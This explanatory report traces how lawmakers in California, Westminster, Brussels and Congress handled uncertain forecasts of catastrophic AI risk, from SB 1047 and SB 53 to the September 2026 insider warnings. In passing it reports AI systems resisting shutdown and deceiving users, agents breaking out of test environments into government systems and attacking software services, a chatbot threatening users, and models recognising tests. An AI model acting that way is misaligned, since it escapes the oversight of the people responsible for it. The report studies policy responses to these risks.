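On 7 August 2024 the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of the legislature in support of the bill. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) conceded that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain. They wrote that without precautions there was "a real possibility" that some catastrophic risks would emerge "within years, rather than decades", but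 gave no probability. They also argued that if the risks were science fiction, companies should have no objection to being accountable for them. But companies would still have reason to object, because they would have to pay for protocols, audits and lawyers even if no catastrophe ever came.

Prominent researchers opposed the bill too. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* lists Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Meta's chief AI scientist among the critics.

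Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat and her party's senior member on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on the same day as the four professors. In her letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she said the bill was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected "demonstrable" ones such as misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models had caused mass casualties or helped create weapons. Some of her other objections would hold even if the forecasts were right. For instance, she argued that the bill tied liability to guidance that did not exist, because developers had no standard tests for critical harm.

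Wiener answered four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He said that the bill addressed "tangible" risks that the leading developers themselves acknowledged, such as new pathogens and attacks on the electric grid, rather than "Terminator" scenarios. The federal standards agency had already published a detailed draft of the guidance, he wrote, and legislators who waited for standards to become completely clear would "never enact any legislation at all".

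Wiener was moving the bill away from the most disputed forecasts. In June the Assembly committee had presented it as a response to losing control of AI, "potentially resulting in human extinction". The bill still addressed loss of control, because its June text also covered models that committed serious crimes on their own. Wiener's evidence on pathogens was also partly a forecast, since he quoted an MIT biologist who expected models to be able to create new pathogens "soon".

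Eight House Democrats from California, including Lofgren, then urged Newsom to veto SB 1047. Government Technology reported that they saw "very little public safety benefit" in it. According to the House Science Committee Democrats, Ro Khanna was one of the eight. Ten months later, Khanna asked Jack Clark of Anthropic whether high-risk AI should face mandatory third-party checks, which the bill would have required.

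### What Newsom asked for

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of large models, while leaving out smaller, specialised models that might prove just as dangerous. He also would not accept a solution without an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

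Lofgren wanted evidence of harm. Newsom's phrase is harder to interpret, but a trajectory includes where a technology is going, which nobody can observe yet, so he seems to have wanted a forecast with better evidence behind it. Both politicians opposed SB 1047, but a legislature could meet Newsom's demand before a disaster and might not be able to meet Lofgren's until after one.

### The expert report and SB 53

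After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Li, who had criticised SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. The group published its report in June 2025, and Wiener used it to write a new bill, SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill as it stood that July, quotes the report at length.

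The working group drew precedents from two industries. It cited tobacco companies, which concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer, to argue that AI developers should disclose their internal research and risk assessments. It argued for outside assessment by citing energy companies, which had privately documented "speculative yet potentially irreversible consequences", including in simulations of future harm. The energy case is closer to the dispute over AI because the companies withheld a forecast. Neither precedent fits completely, because AI developers, as the working group warned, do not fully understand their own technology. A law that makes them disclose everything they know may therefore still miss the most important risks.

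SB 53 kept the concern with catastrophe but changed what a developer had to do about it:

| | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, July 2025, with committee amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Illegal if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Legal, but the developer must publish its reasons |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut down models it controls | The developer must disclose whether it can |
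| Outside audits | From 2028, before release | From 2030, once a year, against the developer's own protocol |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat |
| Penalty | Up to 10% of development cost, then 30% | A civil penalty, with no amount in the July text |

Developers would choose their own safety standards under SB 53, and the attorney general could penalise them for failing to publish those standards or for making false statements about catastrophic risk. Newsom signed a later version in September 2025.

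### Agreement without a shared forecast

People with very different forecasts can support a disclosure law, so it should be easier to agree on. If companies publish their safety plans, people who expect AGI in three years may get a warning, and those who expect it in 50 lose little. The Assembly committee cited Sam Altman's suggestion that AGI could be "a few thousand days" away, Dario Amodei's view that it might come sooner, and a sceptical newspaper article, but none of SB 53's requirements depended on which of them was right.

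The votes in the legislature are poor evidence for this explanation. The state Senate had already passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1, and it passed SB 53 by 37 to 0 before the July amendments added the disclosure rules. The change was clearer outside the legislature. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1047 outright but opposed SB 53 only "unless amended". Two other business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed both bills.

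Cost probably explains much of the shift. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024) criticized SB 1047 for "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability" and for its shutdown rules, and a company could make those complaints whatever it expected of AI. A cheaper law also has a lower break-even probability, the probability of harm above which a measure is worth its cost. A rule certain to prevent $1 billion in damage breaks even at a 50% risk if it costs $500 million and at a 1% risk if it costs $10 million. People who put the risk at 5% and at 60% would disagree about the $500 million rule but agree that the $10 million rule is worthwhile. A disclosure rule is much less certain to prevent harm, so its break-even probability is higher than its low cost suggests.

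The evidence had changed too. In April 2025, eight months after Lofgren wrote, OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats, and the working group quoted this in its report. The statement was still a prediction, but it concerned the near future and came from a company with a commercial reason to play down the danger.

SB 53, the narrower law, therefore made the forecasts matter less, but this mainly disadvantaged the pessimists. If a developer decided to release a model that posed a catastrophic risk, SB 1047 would have let the state stop it, while the July text of SB 53 would only have given the public an explanation.

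### The case for waiting, and the reply

Serious arguments support the demand for demonstrated harm. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of AGI risk are not meaningful because there is no past data to calibrate them against. Lofgren had cited Kapoor's research in her letter. Rules based on such estimates could burden useful technology without any benefit, and Lofgren feared that developers would stop releasing the open models on which smaller companies depend. Seventeen researchers, including Li, took a more moderate position. They wrote that risks should meet a "high evidentiary standard" if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", which leaves room for lighter measures on weaker evidence.

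*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes all of these people and replies that requiring a high standard of proof can prevent anyone from collecting it. Companies hold much of the relevant information and disclose it selectively. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Companies also have a reason not to record dangers, since lawyers advise them that an engineer's warning could help an opponent in court. A legislature that waits for evidence may therefore be waiting for documents that nobody will create unless the law requires them.

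They add that a good record is weak evidence of safety when the feared event has never happened. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded, and those successes helped engineers discount the warnings.

The proposal by Casper and his co-authors depends on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Casper and his co-authors accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly. They list 15 process measures, including registering advanced models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February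 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one.

On this argument, Lofgren and Newsom had a respectable case against SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models, but a much weaker one against its protocols and incident reports. The two camps were closer on policy than their rhetoric suggested. SB 53 is close to what the three researchers recommend, and so is the working group's report, even though Li helped write both that report and the article the researchers criticise.

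Some of the reply is less convincing. Casper and colleagues set a passage from the House Democrats' letter beside statements by a doctor defending tobacco in 1965 and a physicist opposing climate action in 1990, and invite readers to guess which is which. The wording is strikingly similar, but people who ask for evidence of a danger that turns out to be imaginary would also sound like this, so the resemblance doesn't show who is right about AI. The researchers also describe the burden of process rules as light, yet they expect the rules to work partly because courts and the public could scrutinise the documents. That scrutiny gives a company that fears liability some reason to resist a disclosure law.

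Politicians can also apply the demand for evidence to whichever harms they already doubt. Lofgren listed discrimination among the demonstrable risks, but Jacob Helberg, a technology adviser speaking about the current presidential administration's priorities, called action on AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem" because he saw no massive evidence of such discrimination.

### When state lawmakers listened to academics

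Idaho had a similar dispute in 2019 over software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The House committee's first version of the bill would have required proof that such tools were free of bias. An opponent from the state's association of defence lawyers called bias in the algorithms "a theoretical potential problem" and said the unfairness of cash bail was a real one. The Republican sponsor dropped the requirement and kept a rule that the tools' workings must be open to inspection. As with SB 53, lawmakers who disagreed about the harm agreed on a measure that could help detect it, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously.

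*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examined this case and three others. It also surveyed state legislators in the winter of 2021–22, following up an earlier email experiment. Of the 7,355 legislators invited, about 2% responded, representing 129 offices in 44 states. Nobody from California took part, and Republicans were somewhat over-represented. Of the respondents, 65% wanted to start regulating AI immediately rather than wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The survey took place before ChatGPT existed, so few respondents are likely to have had a particular AGI forecast in mind.

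The legislators also ranked seven groups by how important it was to listen to them. Republicans ranked private companies far higher than Democrats did. But both parties, on average, ranked academics and think tanks second on AI's ethical and social implications and third on security and competitiveness.

Two Colorado bills suggest how much this willingness mattered. In 2021, insurers and business groups fought civil rights and consumer groups over the use of AI in insurance pricing. No academic testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. In 2022, six academics supported limits on facial recognition by police and schools, and some Republicans voted for a fairly strict law. The academics may have helped, but the police chiefs' association also favoured a pause, and only two witnesses opposed the bill. The six academics also agreed with each other, whereas Bengio and Li took opposite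 sides in California, so legislators there could not simply defer to the professors.

Jacobson and colleagues argue that deference to experts weakened when AI became tied to issues on which the parties already had positions. In 2019, Illinois legislators of both parties agreed that employers should tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against making certain employers report applicants' race, although the bill had no means of enforcement. They also blame better-coordinated lobbying and the move from light rules to demanding ones. As AI's unknown risks came to seem more concrete, lawmakers had less reason to turn to academics for guidance. The evidence for this last part of their account is thinner, because the case studies stop in 2022 and include only bills that became law. In the Idaho case, a trade group for bail insurers,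 whose business the software threatened, helped draft the bill, so not all of the early consensus came from respect for neutral expertise.

### The "Frontier AI Legislators" chat

Some state lawmakers now check what they hear with each other. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* describes "Frontier AI Legislators", a private group chat on Signal founded by New York State Assembly member Alex Bores. Its nine members came from seven states and included Wiener and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the California Assembly committee that analysed both of his bills.

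Members of the group share bill language and compare what lobbyists tell them. Bores said lobbyists were going from state to state and sometimes saying different things to different people. Bauer-Kahan uses the group to check whether the accounts are consistent and to ask "What is real?" Legislators can catch such contradictions without understanding how a model works, but comparing accounts won't expose a wrong forecast if a lobbyist or scientist gives everyone the same one.

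The group has also affected legislation. Bores and his co-sponsor removed a weakened section on outside audits from New York's AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, partly because colleagues elsewhere feared lobbyists would treat it as the most any state should demand. The group had no Republican members when Axios reported on it.

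## Briefings in Westminster and a disputed forecast in Brussels

A British MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend most of their time on constituents' problems. Some members of the House of Lords have no staff. In late 2024 ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, began offering MPs and peers private briefings of about 45 minutes. They could ask far more questions than a committee hearing allows, but nobody was there to argue against ControlAI's position.

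### What ControlAI told parliamentarians

*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* is the fullest account of the briefings, but Leticia García Martínez, who wrote it, runs them and is therefore describing the success of her own campaign. She counts 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126 of them, and the other 14 were for staff only. About 42% of the sample were MPs, 35% were members of the Lords and 22% sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures.

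In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) explains that she learned not to begin by saying that AI could cause human extinction. Members would immediately ask how, and as a policy adviser from a campaign group, she lacked the authority to give a convincing answer. Instead, she showed them the one-sentence statement on extinction that Altman and many AI scientists had signed in 2023, and let them read the list of names. Some remarked, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." She then explained why the signatories were worried. Her main point was that developers train AI systems on data rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and do not really understand the result.

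This approach suits a listener who cannot judge the technical argument. But the 2023 statement gives no probability or date, and a list of worried experts doesn't show how many others are not worried. Some members objected that company leaders might be exaggerating AI's power in order to attract investment. García Martínez replied that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak about the risks, and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. That is good evidence that they were sincere, but they could still be wrong about the risk.

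She estimated in May 2025 that 80–85% of the members she briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly through occasional use of chatbots. One staffer considered ChatGPT "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Members were very surprised to hear that when AI systems deceive their users or resist being shut down, no engineer has programmed them to. One had assumed that a company's board would stop any project with unacceptable risks. Several said that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that it was refreshing to hear about the dangers.

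García Martínez also warns that British politicians are too polite to tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time. She therefore judged the briefings by whether members acted afterwards, above all by whether they signed ControlAI's own statement.

### What the signatures show

Staff and MPs who saw the statement early on predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers she had met had signed, and by February 2026 the total was over 100. In a later assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author put the total at 125 by 5 May 2026, including 93 in Westminster. They report that about 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting.

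That assessment is not independent of ControlAI. Members of a volunteer group that ControlAI staff helped found wrote it, took much of their data from ControlAI, and declare the conflict of interest. Fortune (2026) also reported more than 125 supporters that July. In the same article, Fortune warned that artificial general intelligence could be as little as three years away and then equated it with superintelligence.

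The number of signatures is probably about right, but the signatories' beliefs are less clear. The statement opens with the fact that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority, which is true whether or not they are right. The next claim is that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", with no estimate of when anyone might build one. The statement ends with a request that the government keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI. A member who thought extinction very unlikely could sign it. It does not mention prohibition, though ControlAI argued for that in later conversations.

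More than 40 of the 125 signatories probably signed without a briefing, since a 48.5% success rate would yield only about 80 signatures from the 160 or so meetings that lgonza and the co-author count. This fits García Martínez's account of how the campaign grew. Once it had 40 or 50 supporters, they began introducing her to colleagues, and members found it easier to sign when people they trusted had already done so. Many of the later signatories may have been relying on another politician's judgement of the experts.

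Some members did more than sign. In January 2026 Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, pressed a minister about superintelligence in the Lords, according to the official record on Parallel Parliament (2026). He quoted the head of MI5 on "potential future risks" from AI that escapes human control, and the government's AI Security Institute on what could happen "in a worst-case scenario". He named both sources and kept their qualifications. In March Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. ControlAI helped draft the amendment and also drew up a bill against superintelligence that Sobel introduced. Bills from individual members very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

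Ministers, who control most legislation, had at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, but only about one with ControlAI, according to lgonza and a co-author.

### How a Lords committee judged the danger

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee had examined the same dispute in public before ControlAI's campaign began. According to a transcript published by UK Parliament, its chair, Baroness Stowell, asked Phil Blunsom, an Oxford computer scientist, to describe the debate between people who see limited risks in large language models and people who see an existential risk, and to say where the models fit into it. Blunsom had just told the committee that he was also chief scientist of Cohere, a company that sells such models.

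In *Large language models and generative AI*, published in February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee sorted the risks by severity and judged how likely each was within a fixed period. It did not try to settle whether superintelligence would eventually be dangerous. It expected the more immediate problems to be limited ones, such as cyberattacks, terrorist material and disinformation. It considered a catastrophe, meaning thousands of deaths in Britain and tens of billions of pounds in damage, unlikely within three years but could not rule it out. It acknowledged a "non-zero likelihood" of an existential disaster at some point, but thought it almost certain that none would happen within three years and highly likely that none would within ten.

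A legislature can use this kind of judgement because it states the harm and the period, so anyone can check it later. The three years end in February 2027. But the committee also found no warning indicators for a rapid, uncontrollable growth in dangerous capabilities, as SCL, a society for technology lawyers, noted in its summary. If a catastrophe could arrive without warning, several years without one are weak evidence that the next three will be safe. Stowell left this out when she presented the findings. In remarks quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon, she warned against missing opportunities out of caution over "far-off and improbable risks".

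When the Lords debated the report that November, one peer complained that only seven of its 259 paragraphs dealt with existential risk (Parallel Parliament, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024). In the same speech, the peer borrowed an argument from the astronomer Lord Rees, who compared precautions against global catastrophe to fire insurance on a house, which people buy even though they don't expect a fire.

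The peer could accept the committee's low probabilities and still reach a different conclusion. They disagreed about how probable a catastrophe must be to justify precautions, and that threshold can be very low when the possible loss is enormous. The committee had recommended mandatory safety tests for high-risk models as a precaution. But it also said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, so it evidently wanted less precaution than the peer did.

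### From human rights to a "tipping point"

In 2025 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses, began its own inquiry into AI. Lord Alton, who chaired some of the sessions, quoted Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton on existential threats, according to a post on his website (Alton, 2025). That December the committee questioned Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that nobody will be able to control superintelligence, and Ethan Mollick, a business professor who studies how people use AI (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025). By September 2026 Sobel was chairing the committee, and another ControlAI signatory, the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne, was a member.

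Yet the committee based its call for an AI bill mainly on harms that were already happening. The summary of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) gives the examples of sexualised deepfakes, biased profiling of prisoners, unjustified disciplinary action against workers and facial recognition without consent. The committee wanted a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), Sobel said that AI's impact was "hard to accurately predict" but that the country was clearly unprepared for it.

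The committee's remit explains much of this choice. Members may also have found it easier to agree on a bill that did not depend on anyone's forecast, as lawmakers in California did with SB 53. The government had two months to respond to the committee's 20 recommendations, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026).

Two months later, a House of Commons committee came closer to sharing ControlAI's concerns. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, concluded that the most capable models were advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. It identified ten gaps in British law, including no power to stop dangerous AI and no controls on models that companies use internally. The MPs could also point to recent incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments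 and entered government systems. The Lords committee had no comparable incidents to consider in 2024.

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of Commons committee chairs, that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, where AI might improve itself without human direction. He relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute, a research body inside the government. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), he read out the institute's conclusion that, on the current course, AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, including its caveat "we believe, though remain highly uncertain". The institute also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

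Burnham promised a new Cabinet committee on AI and said he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety among the G20 countries in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also promises to pass a cybersecurity bill, but does not mention the general AI bill that the human rights committee wanted.

There is little evidence that ControlAI's briefings caused this change. ControlAI had briefed the Prime Minister's office by May 2026, but Burnham did not become Prime Minister until July. He spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before the hearing, and days earlier a cyberattack, apparently assisted by AI, had forced services at the pensions ministry offline. The briefings may still have mattered in Parliament, where more members now understood what he was talking about.

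### "Already next year"

In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU budget that during negotiations over the current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but "now we expect this to happen already next year" (The National, 2025). She did not say who had made either forecast. The EU plans its budget seven years at a time, so a 25-year error would be a strong reason to prepare for surprises.

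In an open letter published that November by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, 73 scientists asked her to withdraw the statement, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). They called the statement "unscientific and inaccurate". By then the Commission had disclosed its sources, after what the scientists described as a lengthy process. According to the letter, reproduced in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), the sources were statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Shrishak and Birhane (2025) reported in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that the letter had more than 200 signatories a week later.

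The phrase "we expect" therefore made the views of three American executives sound like those of a public institution. Listeners who knew that the forecast came from people who sell AI systems and chips could have given it less weight.

Von der Leyen also gave the forecast without its definition. A month after her speech, Clark of Anthropic gave Congress a similar date, but he described the "powerful AI" he meant. Her phrase, "approach human reasoning", is vaguer, and someone could argue that AI had done so years earlier. The year she named is now nearly over, and nobody can tell whether her forecast was right.

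Clark also said only that it could be possible to build such a system by then, not that anyone would. "We expect this to happen" presents it as the likely outcome. An official who reads only that version might plan for a single date that the forecaster had offered as an early possibility.

The scientists' objection was partly too strong. They dismissed the executives' statements as marketing "driven by profit-motive and ideology rather than empirical evidence and formal proof", but no forecast of this kind can come with a formal proof. A motive to exaggerate does not make a forecast false either, as the company leaders' results in Todd's scorecard suggest. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports that the scientists also asked von der Leyen to seek impartial scientific evidence. That request was better justified, because she would have needed such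 evidence even if the executives turned out to be right.

Critics spent months tracing the source of her forecast, whereas Burnham named his source as he spoke. He also asked the institute to publish its letter the same afternoon, so anyone could compare his words with *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). But in the quotation it prepared for the press, his office omitted the words "highly uncertain" and simply stated that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point".

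## Congress after the insiders' warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic, wrote on X that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Members of Congress read his warning there twelve weeks before Burnham received one in a letter from a government institute. By 11 September dozens of members had called for urgent action. Within another week the House had left for the election campaign without passing a broad AI law.

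### From a resignation to a recess

Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and was leaving the industry. He argued that the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, though he did not accuse them of faking it. He said researchers saw the hazards but carried on because they thought a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

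Coxon wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out, but he gave no probability. The next day Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed with him and estimated the probability at more than 10% "within the next decade". Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. A colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction "could happen in the next few years", as Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Members therefore had three different time frames but only one probability, which was Hubinger's personal estimate.

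The insiders seemed sincere. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon had given up his equity in Anthropic to leave, and Hubinger was publicly criticising his own employer's position. But Coxon's experience was easy to misread. In the headline of *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), Fortune credited him with three years "at the lab", whereas Solender reported that he had been at Anthropic for just four months.

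More alarming news followed. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) mentions Anthropic's statement that it had halted several efforts by scientists whose research could have produced biological weapons. It also mentions a newspaper report that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a software service, two months before they attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. That weekend Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to slow down. Sam Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year "given everything happening with safety". Members who spoke up the following week were reacting to all of this.

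The House planned to sit for only four more days before a six-week recess that would end after the November election. Speaker Mike Johnson used some of that time for a bill on data centres' electricity costs, which the House passed. In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune was working with Amy Klobuchar on an AI bill whose text they had not released. Thune's deputy, John Barrasso, saw no solution ready for a vote, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Several Republican senators said their policy lunch on 15 September did not cover AI regulation in any depth.

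Some members doubted that Congress could act at all. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed other things it had failed to do, such as passing a budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" (ABC News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026).

### The reasons members gave

Some members believed the insiders. "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency," said Johnny Olszewski, a Maryland Democrat. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said they would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Ro Khanna published a five-step plan that included certifying new models and creating a federal agency, Semafor reported. Two years earlier, Khanna had joined the House Democrats who asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, so he apparently now accepted much stricter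 rules, at least at the federal level.

The senior Democrat on one House committee discounted the warning because it was so extreme. "I think he's wrong," the member told Solender anonymously, referring to Coxon, and added that people who make such predictions usually undermine "their credibility". Discounting extreme claims is sensible for most of what legislators hear from lobbyists, but it means this member would also disbelieve an accurate description of a real extreme danger. García Martínez had met a similar problem in Westminster, so she stopped opening her briefings with extinction. The Democrat did think Congress needed "a better handle" on AI, but preferred to have a new select committee "do that work for me".

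Other members suspected the companies' motives for requesting regulation. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, saw "an awful lot of what appeared to be rent-seeking", meaning that the companies wanted the government to protect them from competitors. Scott said that when he was governor of Florida, people who asked for regulation wanted no competition. Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were creating demand for security products they would later sell. All three senators spoke to the reporter behind Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026). By contrast, Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, thought regulating AI would be simpler than fixing the national debt because "Everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated".

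These suspicions are reasonable about Amodei and Altman, whose companies could afford compliance costs that might ruin a smaller rival. They fit Coxon badly, since he gave up his equity and left the industry. Scott also argued that nobody with a family should build something that would kill that family. Coxon had in effect explained that people do it anyway because they expect a competitor to build it faster if they stop.

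Wimbish and Dayen, critics on the left, suggest that the companies may have wanted to slow down because of their heavy spending rather than for safety. They describe the companies' plans to coordinate as the makings of a cartel. They may be right, but a company can have both a financial reason and a good safety reason to slow down.

Competition with China gave members a reason to reject a slowdown without disputing the forecasts. Budd said that American companies did not need to slow down "because China's not slowing down", and Johnson said that the United States would lose its edge under a moratorium. A member could accept Hubinger's estimate in full and still make this argument if they expected Chinese companies to run the same risk anyway.

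Johnson also deferred to the industry. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said, and if they wanted to slow down, they should. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator from North Carolina, wanted the companies to work out their own rules first, some of which Congress could then turn into law. But Coxon's main complaint was about competition, and if each company keeps going because it expects the others to, telling them all that they are free to stop won't help much. Amodei suggested in his essay that the biggest companies be allowed to coordinate, which addresses this problem but gives Cruz, Wimbish and Dayen more reason for suspicion.

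### Trump's "hoax" and the Republicans who disagreed

On 14 September President Trump wrote on Truth Social that AI "destroying Humanity" was a hoax, and he compared it with the investigations and impeachments he had faced. He also called the issue a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy" (post linked in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

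Trump's question works better as an argument for taking the companies seriously, because people usually give a statement more weight when it goes against the speaker's interests. Cruz and Trump distrusted the same request for incompatible reasons. Cruz thought the rules would entrench the large companies, while Trump thought strong rules would ruin them.

More than a dozen Republican lawmakers then told the news network MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously. The network's report called this an "unusually broad break" with the president, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Ralph Norman of South Carolina did not think the concerns were a hoax, and Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey warned against being "cavalier". John Kennedy had asked witnesses in 2023 to assume that part of the AI community might kill everyone. He now described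 "The Terminator risk", in which AI became something like an independent species that no longer worked for people.

They had different reasons for disagreeing. Tillis said that anyone calling it a hoax should look at what Anthropic and other companies "have seen", an appeal to observed behaviour. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America", which shows that he had thought about voters but gives little evidence of how he judged the risk. Josh Hawley of Missouri and Nick Langworthy of New York argued that Congress had a legitimate role in regulating AI.

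Johnson defended the president, saying that someone had created a catastrophe 49 days before the election and that the media had got "spun up". He said Trump meant only that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". Johnson had treated a probability as a prediction, which nobody had made, and then rejected that prediction. Robert Atkinson had done much the same in April, when he answered Eli Crane's question about destruction by saying what he expected to happen.

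### What each bill assumes

Members had several bills to choose from, and most did not require them to settle who was right about the next decade.

| Proposal | Main provisions | What a supporter has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act (Jay Obernolte, Republican; Lori Trahan, Democrat) | Large developers publish safety frameworks that cover catastrophic risk; federal law displaces state laws on AI development for three years | Disclosure is worth its cost, and the country can do without state rules for three years |
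| Testing bill (Hawley, Republican; Richard Blumenthal, Democrat) | The Energy Department tests advanced AI for loss of control and other dangers | The government needs better evidence |
| Kill Switch Act (Ted Lieu, Democrat; Nathaniel Moran, Republican) | Powerful models have an off switch that a human operates; the Department of Homeland Security can order a shutdown | A model might escape control, and the switch would still work |
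| Liability bill (Hawley, announced 29 September) | Developers pay for reckless design, and users for reckless deployment | Courts can deal with the harm afterwards |
| Pause and ban (Sanders, independent; Casar, Democrat; planned) | Advanced AI development pauses, and superintelligence becomes illegal | A catastrophe is likely enough and close enough to justify stopping |

The Sanders and Casar proposal depends most on a forecast, but its two halves depend on it differently. A ban on superintelligence has little downside if nobody could build it for 50 years, so even a sceptic might accept it. A pause on advanced AI would have immediate downsides, so its break-even probability is much higher.

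The testing bill suits a legislature that cannot decide which experts to believe, because it would produce evidence. Since June, the administration had asked companies, through an executive order, to voluntarily submit advanced models for a 30-day government review, according to Fortune (2026). Hawley said he was glad that the administration was doing some testing informally, and he wanted "a little more process around it". To support the bill, a member needs only to think that the risk is uncertain and that tests could reduce the uncertainty. The second belief is open to doubt, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

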